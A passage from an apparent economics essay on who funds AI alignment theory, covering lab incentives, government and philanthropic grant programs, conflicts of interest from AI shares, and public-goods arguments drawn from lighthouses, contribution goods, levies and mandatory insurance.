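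This seems to conflict with the study of American manufacturers by Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, in which the harm from helping rivals outweighed the benefit of advertising. The results probably differ because a theorem about fluids does almost nothing to improve a rival's chatbot, so publishing it does the lab little harm. Much of agent theory also does little for rivals' current products. But hardly any customers have heard of its open problems, so a proof about agents with partial information would bring the lab little publicity, however important it was for safety.

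Alignment theory also has fewer problems that a lab could use in this way. The Clay Institute stated exactly what would count as a solution to Navier–Stokes, and a computer could check the answer. In agent theory, much of the work is finding the right definitions. A lab can't announce that it has solved the problem of defining an agent if researchers don't agree on what would count as a solution.

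Many mathematicians think even famous problems are a poor guide to what research is worth doing. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026). It argues that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as a benchmark. The medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they see a solution as a proxy for understanding, which has traditionally come from years of talks, simplification and teaching. They fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas. They also complain that companies rush to announce results without isolating the new methods or properly citing earlier work.

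A week later, more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that its standards have changed before. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks mathematicians can learn to interpret AI proofs together, as they did with that proof. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, also declined to sign.

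In economic terms, the medalists are describing two public goods, a proof and an understanding of it. A lab gets most of its publicity on the day it announces the proof. The slower work of explaining it falls largely on mathematicians the lab doesn't employ. The medalists warn that AI's ideas will never become "fully alive" unless these mathematicians are willing to do that work.

OpenAI has responded to some of this criticism. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it describes its October results as "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. One result refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic puzzles. Two of the three experts who agreed to lead the study of that proof had helped propose the hypothesis. The arrangement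 still depends on outsiders' time, though OpenAI may gain from helping them, because a proof is better advertising if experts can explain it.

The gap between proving a result and understanding it would matter more in alignment theory than it does for Navier–Stokes, where no one's safety depends on understanding the proof. If labs began to produce alignment theorems for publicity, they might publish many correct proofs and leave others to work out which ones apply to real systems.

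In the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI spent millions of dollars in less than four days on problems that its researcher Noam Brown said they "didn't expect" the model to solve. The same money could have paid several theorists for a year. A company that can afford such a gamble can also afford a group working on agent theory, if its managers think the group is worth having.

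## Funding records: what governments, philanthropists and universities pay for

OpenAI also pays for alignment research outside the company. In February 2026 it pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a grant fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The fund's other backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, several philanthropists and OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

Outside money for alignment has grown quickly since 2024, and some of it clearly goes to theory. But most funders report only their total spending on AI safety, so we have to use their project descriptions to infer how much reaches theorists.

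### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares this with about $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. (Open Philanthropy, which also funds Transformer, has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving.)

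By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

UK AISI has been sympathetic to theory. It deliberately chose research areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrated, and its *Our priority research areas* lists them roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Two of the fund's advisers, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, told AISI that they support the fund because it seeks provable guarantees.

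Several of the funded projects are theoretical. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember, since developers can deliberately make it forget something, which employers can't do with people. Ben Van Roy of Stanford is working on a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

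Other projects combine theory and experiment. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, will test a training algorithm whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict what kind of model training will produce.

AISI's announcement doesn't divide the £27 million between theory and experiments. The limits on grant size imply that the Bergemann and Van Roy projects together received between £100,000 and £2 million. If a third of the 60 projects were theoretical and received average grants, theory would have received £9 million, but that fraction is a guess. Agent theory would have received less, because some of the theory is about other subjects, such as economic incentives.

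The fund's future is uncertain. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. UK AISI later wrote on *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, but part of the reason may be that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and other members of the team that ran the fund had meanwhile left to start Resolution.

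### Safeguarded AI and other public programs

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, Britain's largest program of this kind. The program aims to let people prove that an AI system will behave safely in a particular setting.

The method has three parts. Suppose an AI system will control a power grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of how the grid responds to demand, equipment failures and the controller's actions, including how uncertain they are about each. They then write a safety specification, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout in any year. Finally, someone produces a proof certificate, an argument that a computer can quickly check, showing that the controller meets the specification in that model. If the model describes the real grid inaccurately, the controller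 may violate the specification despite the proof.

Engineers need precise languages for writing down models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 teams hired to work out the theory of these languages. Most are at universities, including Oxford, Edinburgh and Pisa, and a few are at small nonprofits or consist of independent researchers. Their subjects include category theory (a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together) and the logic of programs that involve chance.

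Only one of these projects, Vanessa Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic AI Safety, is plainly agent theory. It belongs to a long-running effort to build a mathematical theory of agents that learn. ARIA lists it and at least six of the other theory projects as closed, which may mean only that the grants ran their full term.

ARIA now says the program aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, and its open call for proposals is about cybersecurity. This work already has users, since companies that run hospital networks or banks want proof that their software is secure. It is further from questions about agents in general, so the £59 million considerably overstates British spending on alignment theory.

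Two US federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, jointly run a newer program called AI Forge. It offers American universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year of work on interpretability, control, robustness or assurance. Assurance could include mathematical guarantees, but agent theory is not one of the named subjects. Canada's AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, have contributed to the Alignment Project.

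### Coefficient Giving and Resolution

Philanthropists now spend far more on AI safety than these programs do. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a small-grants platform, reports $409 million in 2025 from the two Coefficient funds that cover AI and other catastrophic risks. It forecasts about $1 billion for 2026. Most of this money pays for policy work, training programs, security and experiments.

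In July 2026 Coefficient announced its largest known grant for alignment theory, $160 million for Resolution. Of this, $108 million is firm. The other $52 million depends on whether Resolution succeeds in hiring and how much computing power it needs. At the exchange rate Transformer used, the full grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

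Not all of the $160 million should count as theory funding, because Resolution plans to combine proofs with experiments on real models. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within about two years, and wants to buy a lot of computing power so that AI systems can do much of the research. Its founders think theory is well suited to automation because a proof shows more clearly than a rising test score whether an AI system has made progress.

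Resolution lists five areas that interest it:

- **Scalable oversight:** ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, such as debate.
- **Learning theory:** how training shapes what a model learns.
- **Heuristic arguments:** careful estimates of what a model will do, including very rarely, when a full proof is out of reach.
- **Game theory:** how systems with different goals behave toward each other. Resolution puts agent foundations under this heading.
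- **Personas:** patterns in a model's character and behavior.

Agent theory is therefore a small part of the plan. Resolution is interested in it partly as a source of ideas that could improve the training of existing language models, which is a more practical aim than most agent theorists have.

The founders considered joining a lab, which could have given them its unreleased models, good security and a view of how it trains new systems. They give two reasons for staying outside. The first is that they "might need to yell". If they find only obstacles to alignment, they want to be free to say so loudly. The second is that they think safety research at the labs has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches. A lab might promise a theorist freedom, but the theorist would find it hard to refuse urgent work on the next model.

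The founders were raising money for an independent organization, so they had an interest in making this case. But Irving had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, and the publication counts for 2022 to 2024 fit the complaint about narrowness. Resolution expects to face the same pressure toward uniformity and plans to resist it by giving a handful of research directors control over their own hiring and choice of problems.

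The concern about raising alarms goes beyond the usual public-good argument, because a lab might prefer that nobody prove certain results, even if the proofs cost nothing. For example, if a theorem showed that a lab's main safety method could not work, publishing it could drive away customers and invite regulation.

### New institutes for mathematicians

Two other nonprofits started in 2026 with leading university researchers among their founders. One of them, RESI, opened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in August and hopes to repeat what happened in cryptography. People once improvised codes and patched each one after someone broke it. Researchers then defined precisely what makes a code secure and built codes that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. Many of these codes have survived decades of attack.

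RESI wants equally precise definitions of AI safety and designs that satisfy them. It also plans to study whether guarantees still hold when a safe component is built into a larger system, and to prove which goals are impossible. It accepts donations from the public through *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, a page on a fundraising site.

The other nonprofit is the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto co-founded in September, two months after winning a Fields Medal. Coefficient is giving it $10 million, according to Manifund. MAISI will be in the San Francisco Bay Area and hold its first full research semester in January 2027. In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman says that "we don't have the right ideas yet", and that mathematicians are comfortable with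 problems at that stage. The same magazine had reported in July that he was joining OpenAI.

### Small grants for agent theory

Many agent theorists work alone or in groups of two or three and depend on much smaller grants. The Corrigibility Research Fund is one of the few funds for a specific topic in the area. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or shut it down, even when this would prevent it from reaching its goals. In its first round, the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, about $16,500 each. By the end of September 2026, it had also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work.

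ILIAD, which supports foundational alignment research, accepts proposals from people outside the usual academic career path. Manifund found no published figures for the size of its grants. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 small grants a year, many to individuals. It gave away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed the difficulty of making grants to individuals through a larger charity. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is starting with about $1 million and plans to make grants mostly between $10,000 and $150,000.

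The larger Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63 million for 115 grants on a wide range of subjects in its main 2026 round. In October it withdrew a recommendation for John Wentworth, who studies how minds form concepts, because it objected to public statements Wentworth had made. SFF was entitled to do this, but the case shows how vulnerable a theorist can be in a field with few funders. Companies and universities also have values to protect, but they usually give their researchers employment contracts.

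Some people in the field think money is still going to the wrong theorists. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, an anonymous grantmaker favors theory ambitious enough to apply to systems far more capable than people, and mostly makes grants under $50,000. The grantmaker complains that large funders prefer prestigious projects that are easy to understand, while many of the best cheap ones get nothing. This is the impression of one person, who is asking donors for more money to give away.

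The table shows the main programs for which there are both a public figure and some information about theory.

| Program | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Theory of formal languages, software and applications |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 projects, some of them theoretical |
| Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | Theory, experiments and computing |
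| MAISI | $10 million | Mathematics of AI safety |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | $207,000 | Research on corrigibility |

These amounts cover different periods, so we can't add them up to get a yearly total. The largest programs fund theory alongside other work, and the clearest example of funding for a topic in agent theory is hundreds of times smaller.

### How much depends on AI shares

Some of this money comes from early investors in Anthropic. The investors in the company's first large funding round, announced in 2021, included Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Moskovitz is Coefficient's main donor, and Tallinn founded SFF's grant program and remains its largest funder. Schmidt funds Schmidt Sciences, which has given more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects. The Center for Emerging Risk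 Research is now Macroscopic, which plans to give away up to $100 million in 2026. All of them also had other wealth, so we can't tell how much of their giving comes from AI shares.

Future funding may depend much more on those shares. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That figure, which Berger presents as a projection from a model, is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Most of the money would go to other causes, but even 1 percent would give alignment theory about $400 million a year.

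The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological threats, cyberattacks and effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. By November it had announced $815 million across all its programs and paid out nearly $200 million, but it had not published a list of the AI resilience grants. We cannot tell from these figures whether any theorist has received a grant.

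Funders who expect more money later can also change what they spend now. EA Funds points out that Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell, which works on global health, from $175 million to $1 billion because it expects more donations later. A funder of alignment theory could reason the same way, especially if it thinks early research is worth more than later research. If the listings then failed, it would have to cut back just after new institutes had hired their staff.

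Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of AI shares and gives away 5 percent of their value each year, or $500 million. Alignment theory might receive $20 million of that. If the shares lost half their value, funding for theory would fall to $10 million, even though the work would be no less useful. A university endowment has a similar problem, but it usually holds shares in many industries.

Donors can also have a conflict of interest. One with a fortune in a lab's shares would lose money if a grantee proved that the lab's methods were unsafe. Two funders have taken precautions. Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, invest in AI companies, they will by default donate the shares to a malaria charity, to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy independent. This rule doesn't cover shares that Coefficient's other donors own. Astralis,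 a European funder, refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees.

### What universities support

Universities also pay for theory through professors' salaries, which counts of AI safety funding rarely include. Georgia Tech's share of the work on hallucination is an example. If 50 professors earning $200,000 each spent a fifth of their time on alignment theory, universities would be contributing $2 million a year without anyone recording it.

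Universities also receive many of the grants described above, including most of ARIA's theory contracts. Other money reaches them through nonprofits such as FAR.AI, a safety research group that has $12 million from Coefficient to give to academics and independent researchers. According to its page *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI considers only people nominated by experts, because it has too few staff to judge open applications. This favors theorists who are already known in the field.

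Some gifts to universities fund work other than research. Goldberg (2026) describes one from Good Ventures to the University of Toronto that helps Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, speak publicly about the dangers of AI.

Academic careers suit theory partly because researchers get credit for publishing first, which gives them a reason to release results that a company might keep secret. A proof is also a normal academic product. A mathematician can prove a theorem about agents without access to a frontier model and submit it to a journal, where a referee can check it.

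But the same system of credit is slow, and it discourages researchers from sharing unfinished ideas, since someone else might complete them first. MAISI plans to skip peer review when necessary and publish lecture notes or blog posts instead, and Tsimerman says the institute would be "thrilled to be scooped". RESI also says it values sharing ideas over being the first to publish them.

Researchers who have won a Fields Medal or, like Goldwasser, a Turing Award can give up credit more easily than a doctoral student, who may not get a job after giving away a good idea. RESI promises to support junior researchers' credit and careers, but hiring committees at other institutions will still look at their papers.

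Agent theory also needs good definitions, and Resolution's founders suggest that choosing them may be the hardest part of mathematics. A theorist might spend two years showing that three plausible definitions of a goal all fail, and end with a short paper containing no difficult proof. Proving a harder theorem about a worse definition would probably help the theorist's career more. Journals could reward good definitions, as cryptographers eventually did, but that is easier once researchers have seen a few such definitions succeed.

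Academic freedom also lets a professor take a grant for alignment and spend it on a related problem that colleagues already respect. The anonymous grantmaker avoids academics who have not considered the arguments about superintelligence, believing that they tend to miss the important questions. But a newcomer who ignores a field's assumptions sometimes finds a better question.

The new institutes still need universities to train researchers. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that this will reduce opportunities for younger researchers. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in mathematics before co-founding Resolution. If other senior theorists leave to join such institutes, fewer will remain to train students. MAISI plans seminars and working groups to bring newcomers up to date but hasn't started them.

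### Comparison with the labs' budgets

Frontier labs don't report what they spend on alignment theory, so we can't compare it directly with outside funding. Goldberg quotes Hinton saying that companies put 99 percent of their investment into making models smarter and 1 percent into safety. Hinton gives no source, and the split would be hard to measure because training on human ratings serves both purposes.

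Total budgets are easier to find than spending on theory. Google DeepMind spent about £1.3 billion in 2024, and the whole Alignment Project, which will last more than a year, equals about 2 percent of that. A lab could therefore easily afford a similar program, but DeepMind's total covers everything it does, so we can't infer from it how much the company spends on theory.

Staff numbers allow another rough comparison. If each of the 500 or more people whom Arb Research counted as adjusting models' behavior is paid $500,000 a year, their pay alone comes to at least $250 million a year, more than Resolution's entire grant. But much of their work makes products more useful, and some of them would not call it safety research.

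Resolution says it will pay its researchers well above what universities and nonprofits normally do, though it won't match the shares that labs give their employees. If the full grant supports an average of 50 people for three years, it comes to about $1.1 million per person per year, including computing.

Labs also fund outside research. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, and Anthropic supplied computing when the project began. The two companies created the AI Safety Fund with Google, Microsoft and some philanthropists. The fund had over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It resembles the microchip industry's research consortia. But it has funded projects such as testing the cybersecurity risks of AI agents, which are far from agent theory, and Manifund reports that the fund appears to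 be winding down.

These contributions show that labs will sometimes pay for public research, but they also make it harder to separate lab money from outside money. If we count the Alignment Project as government funding, we understate what labs pay. However, we may overstate their support for theory if we count OpenAI's contribution toward it.

### Shortages of people

Even with accurate totals, we could not tell whether funders spend the right amount, because that depends on what the research is worth. We also could not conclude that another dollar would produce more theory, because funders need people to judge proposals and people able to do the work.

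Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient, argues that a shortage of grantmakers is the main constraint on AI safety. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), he writes that when Coefficient hires one fewer person, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organizations able to use another $10 million each. Muehlhauser answered that some good groups were waiting for Coefficient to review them, and that others would not use more money well enough to meet its standard.

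Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that there was one grantmaker for every 28 people in AI safety, which seemed to him like plenty. A colleague of Muehlhauser's objected that grantmakers also spend time finding founders and creating organizations. None of the five groups Alexander named specializes in theory, so the exchange is little evidence about theorists. Any shortage of qualified judges is probably worse in agent theory, where a grantmaker may need months of study to tell a promising definition from a useless one.

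Experienced theorists are also scarce, and much of the new money has gone to people already in the field. Resolution's first staff came from AISI and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Adam Kalai came to RESI from OpenAI. If Resolution hired 20 theorists, 15 of whom were already doing similar work elsewhere, and their former employers didn't replace them, the grant would add five theorists to the field. It might still make all 20 more productive by putting them in one building with more computing, as Resolution hopes.

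### Whether outside money replaces lab money

Spending records provide the least evidence on whether labs cut their own theory budgets when outsiders pay, as some of the economic models predict. OpenAI says its gift to the Alignment Project "complements our internal alignment work". That may be true, but nobody outside the company knows what OpenAI would have spent on theory without the fund.

AISI has shown some concern about paying for work that would happen anyway. Its Challenge Fund, a separate program with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, is for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". But applicants have an obvious reason to say their research meets this condition, and they may not know whether it does.

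Adding up funders' totals can overstate outside funding. Moskovitz's money appears in the totals for Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons, another grant program, and the same dollar can be counted twice when one funder gives to another. Counting promises as payments also inflates the sum, and a third of Resolution's grant is conditional. Totals can also be too low because records are incomplete. Coefficient's public database did not include the Resolution grant when Manifund checked it.

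The Alignment Project offers a better way to find out what grants change. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. In a year or two, it could ask the other 41 teams whether they did the research anyway. If most did, with money from labs, universities or other funders, many of the 60 grants probably replaced money that would have come from elsewhere. If most dropped the research, the grants probably paid for new work. The funded proposals were presumably stronger, so the fairest comparison would be between those just above and just below the funding cutoff. With about 20 on each side, only a large difference would be convincing, and AISI would need to compare theoretical projects separately to learn what grants change in theory.

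## Policy arguments: whether underprovision means outsiders must pay

Even if labs spend too little on alignment theory, outsiders might choose the wrong projects or pay for work the labs would have done anyway. The case for outside funding therefore depends on how real governments, foundations and universities would spend the money. Economists have debated this kind of question since the 1960s, mostly using research in general and lighthouses as their examples.

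### Real markets and ideal governments

Arrow (1962) concluded that the right amount of invention would require funding from the government or some other body that does not depend on profit. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, objected that Arrow had judged this alternative to the market without examining it properly. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares Arrow's reasoning to that of a figure-skating judge who watches only one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other.

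Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal one, and thought it encouraged three fallacies. The first is to assume that government would do better. Demsetz pointed out that officials also avoid risk, especially the risk of losing an election. The second is to expect improvements to be free. Arrow had complained that inventors cannot fully insure themselves against failure, but Demsetz replied that such insurance may cost more than it is worth, just as some iron ore costs too much to dig up. The third is to wish that people were different. Insured inventors may make less effort, and a policy has to take that as given.

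In a passage that the economics blog Farmer Hayek (2015) reproduces, Demsetz allows an ideal as a standard if we measure every practical alternative against it. He did not claim that markets always do better. Supporters of outside funding can accept this test and apply it to the four-lab example. In the simplest version, the labs spend 4 on theory worth 200 to society, a net gain of 196. Suppose a government spends 100 and wastes three-quarters of it. The useful 25 produces theory worth 500, a net gain of 400. The government would do worse than the labs only if less than about 9 percent of its money paid for useful work.

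That result depends on the large benefit to people outside the industry. If only the labs benefited, their own spending would produce a net gain of 28, while the wasteful government's spending would produce a net loss of 20. The calculation also treats waste as harmless, which some alignment researchers dispute.

### Who paid for lighthouses

Economists long used the lighthouse as an example of a service that only government could provide, since its light helps every passing ship, whether or not the ship's owner pays. *The Lighthouse in Economics* (Coase, 1974) reports that in England between 1610 and 1675, private individuals built at least ten lighthouses, while Trinity House, the guild responsible for navigation marks, built none. Of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales in 1820, private individuals had originally built 34.

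The builders obtained patents from the Crown that let them charge ships for the light. Agents collected the tolls at ports, and larger ships paid more. Some owners became rich. After Parliament decided in 1836 to bring all English lighthouses under Trinity House, the owners of the Skerries lighthouse received £445,000.

Later researchers found that the government had a larger role in providing lighthouses than Coase thought. He believed it had done little more than establish and enforce property rights. Elodie Bertrand's *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing* (2006) challenges his conclusion that private finance worked relatively well. Private owners needed official permission to build and had to replace a lighthouse that a storm destroyed, according to Organizations and Markets' *Was Coase Right About the Lighthouse?* (2006). The Crown also set the tolls and forced shipowners to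 pay, with fines or prison if necessary, according to the review of this research in Candela and Geloso's *The lightship in economics* (2018).

Candela and Geloso then offer a better example of private provision. In 1731 two businessmen, Robert Hamblin and David Avery, moored a ship with a light at the Nore, in the Thames estuary. They raised money from subscribers in advance and charged ships by tonnage, without government help in collecting payment. The lightship made a profit, but Trinity House claimed the sole right to charge for such lights and blocked their plans for more.

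Most ships that used these businessmen's lights had to stop at a port, where somebody could ask for money, but theorists have no similar place to charge labs, which can read a proof anywhere. Advance subscriptions are more promising. In the earlier example, a proof costs $2 million and is worth $1.5 million to one lab and $1 million to each of four others. A theorist could ask each of the five for $400,000 and start work only if all of them agreed. Each lab would gain by paying, and none could get the proof by refusing.

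The labs must believe that the theorist would abandon the project, and that nobody else is about to publish the same proof. Subscriptions also raise no money from people outside the industry. If the proof cost $6 million, the labs would refuse to fund it even if it were worth $30 million to everyone else.

### Research as the price of understanding research

Kealey and Ricketts (2014), in *Modelling science as a contribution good*, question whether people who do no research can benefit much from research by others. They define a pure contribution good as one that everyone who contributes can share and nobody else can use. They argue that science comes close to this because understanding a result takes tacit knowledge, which scientists acquire by doing research and talking to each other.

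Suppose two labs can each spend $3 million on theory. If only one does, the results are worth $2 million to it. If both do, the combined results are worth $4.5 million to each. The table shows what a lab gains or loses, in millions of dollars.

| The lab's choice | If its rival does research | If its rival does none |
|---|---|---|
| Does research | +1.5 | −1 |
| Does none, but can use all its rival's results | +2 | 0 |
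| Does none, and can use none of its rival's results | 0 | 0 |

If a lab can use everything its rival publishes, it does best by doing no research, whatever the rival does, so neither lab does any. But if a lab must do its own research to use its rival's, it should do research whenever it thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to do the same. The labs then need confidence in each other and enough participants to get started, which Kealey and Ricketts call the problem of critical mass.

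Most research lies between these extremes. In this example, a lab that expects its rival to do research will also do some itself if it could otherwise use less than 75 percent of the rival's results.

Several studies that Kealey and Ricketts cite suggest that copying is difficult. Mansfield and colleagues found that imitating 48 products cost, on average, 65 percent as much as inventing them. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins found nobody who had built a certain type of laser from written sources alone. Nearly every laboratory preferred to help visitors who had something to offer in return. In another study, ten of 11 American steel companies regularly exchanged proprietary information with rivals.

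These examples involve machines and factories, but a lab might need only a few theorists to follow work like DeepMind's world-model theorem, which outsiders have already extended. People can benefit from safer AI without understanding the theorem. Scientists in the model earn their reward from products that people will pay for, so the model leaves out much of the benefit of alignment.

Kealey and Ricketts do not rule out subsidies either. They note that new scientific societies often needed money from governments or aristocrats. The Accademia dei Lincei, for example, was founded in Rome in 1603 and collapsed soon after its leader, Federico Cesi, died in 1630. For an established field, their model implies an ideal subsidy equal to the benefit that each new scientist brings to the others. They doubt that anyone could measure this benefit, and warn that scientists would lobby for too much money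 because they all gain when their field grows. Alignment theorists who ask for larger budgets also stand to gain from a larger field.

In a later version of the model, public research funding both attracts and displaces private research. *Crowding in and crowding out within a contribution good model of research* (Damrich, Kealey and Ricketts, 2022) finds that displacement dominates when the public sector pays very high wages, because companies lose the people they need to use new knowledge. New institutes that recruit theorists from labs could do similar harm.

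Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024) cites recent work by Arora and his coauthors in support of Kealey. That work suggests that public science may have done less for productivity than economists expected because companies lack the ability to understand and use it. This is a reason to keep some theorists inside labs, but it doesn't show that the labs would pay for enough theory themselves.

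### Whether funders can recognize good theory

Some alignment researchers would rather have no public funding than a large amount of it. They argue that politicians can't judge the work and would rely on the field's recognized experts. A sudden, large increase in funding would attract people whose projects only sounded relevant. Once these people formed a majority, they would train newcomers, advise the government and decide what counted as success.

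They compare this with cancer research, where money may also have attracted weak work, but where clinical trials eventually show which treatments help patients. Alignment theory has no equivalent test, and a theorem can be correct but irrelevant to any dangerous AI system. Some also fear that public money would speed up work on making AI more capable.

Other researchers reply that governments already support excellent work in difficult subjects. France pays for many permanent academic posts, and its mathematicians have won about a fifth of all Fields Medals. Public money has also supported much of machine learning, which has made rapid progress even though its leading conferences reject most submissions. But researchers in both fields can usually recognize success, because mathematicians can check a proof and machine-learning researchers can test whether a program works.

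Private funders have trouble judging theory too. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 donation to a program that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. The donor gave partly because large funders had moved away from agent foundations, but admitted not knowing how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to rely on experts. A government funding this kind of research would also have to rely on experts.

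In reply, Nora Ammann, a co-founder of the program, described intriguing theories that never led to anything useful because they lacked contact with experiments. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, doubted that Darwin or Claude Shannon had depended much on immediate feedback from existing systems. Lucas Teixeira, the program's research director, suspected that Shannon had still benefited from the practical technology of the time. Funders who insisted on quick experimental results would exclude some weak theory and probably most agent theory.

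The source of the money therefore matters less than who chooses the projects. A government could use several small panels with different tastes, so that one mistaken majority could not control the field, and increase its spending slowly enough for the panels to learn from failures. Competing private funders offer similar protection only if they don't all follow the same experts.

### Ways to pay

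Funders and governments can pay for theory directly, change the labs' incentives or make the labs pay together. Each approach solves a different problem.

| Method | What it fixes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Theorists can work on results nobody can sell | Funders may choose badly or replace lab money |
| Prizes | Funders pay only for success and needn't choose a team in advance | Theorists need money before they succeed, and someone must define success |
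| Tax credits | Labs pay less for each dollar of theory | Labs may relabel other research as theory |
| Levy on labs | No lab can avoid paying its share | Labs may gain control of the spending |
| Joint research body | Labs share costs and results | Labs leave out most of the benefit to outsiders |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurers gain when accidents become rarer | Insurers have little reason to support speculative theory |

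Prizes work better for settling a precise conjecture than for finding the right definition of an agent. If a prize committee announced a definition too early, theorists might spend years proving things about the wrong one.

Tax credits leave the choice of projects to the labs, which know their own systems best. But Kealey and Ricketts cite a warning from the economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen that even if a credit raises research spending, the government might have used the lost revenue for something with a higher social return. A credit would also do little for agent theory at a lab whose managers think it is worthless.

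A levy on labs is the closest equivalent to the lighthouse tolls. Coase defended Britain's system, in which shipowners pay for lighthouses and a committee representing them reviews the budget. He thought this was more efficient than general taxation because shipowners had a reason to question every expense. Labs would have the same reason to question spending on theory, and their engineers could say which results were useful.

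But shipowners want lighthouses to work, while a lab might not want a theorist to prove that its main safety method can't work. Labs would also set the levy too low, because they would ignore the benefit to people outside the industry. The government could instead set the rate and let labs advise on the research without a veto. A fixed levy wouldn't make any lab more careful with its own models, since a reckless lab would pay as much as a cautious one.

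Competitors can set up a joint body, as American nuclear plant owners did after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They realized that one company's failure could ruin them all, so they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and shares good practices. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites a study of industry self-regulation which argues that the constant threat of tighter government regulation helped keep the arrangement going. AI companies have a similar interest in their shared reputation, but that may lead them to study near-term accidents before they pay for theory about future agents.

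### The insurance proposal

In a December 2025 article, Trout proposes that governments require a few leading AI developers to carry insurance against specific catastrophes, with coverage of perhaps $2 billion or more per company. A developer could not use an insurer that it owned and that covered nobody else, because such an insurer would have little reason to correct its parent company's mistakes.

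Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse coverage on this scale. The labs could then do what nuclear plant operators did and form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies to provide the coverage jointly. Either way, a single insurer would probably cover all the leading labs.

That insurer would have a reason to pay for research that every lab could use. Suppose each of four labs has a 1 percent chance per year of an accident that costs the insurer $2 billion. The insurer then expects to pay $80 million a year in claims. If research costing $5 million a year cut the chance of an accident by a tenth at every lab, the insurer would save $8 million a year. A single lab would save only $2 million a year, so it would not fund the research alone.

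Competing insurers would have less reason to fund the research. An insurer that paid for research to make its customers safer might lose them to a rival that had not and offered a lower price. Trout concludes that requiring insurance could in effect force the labs or their insurers into a joint venture on safety research.

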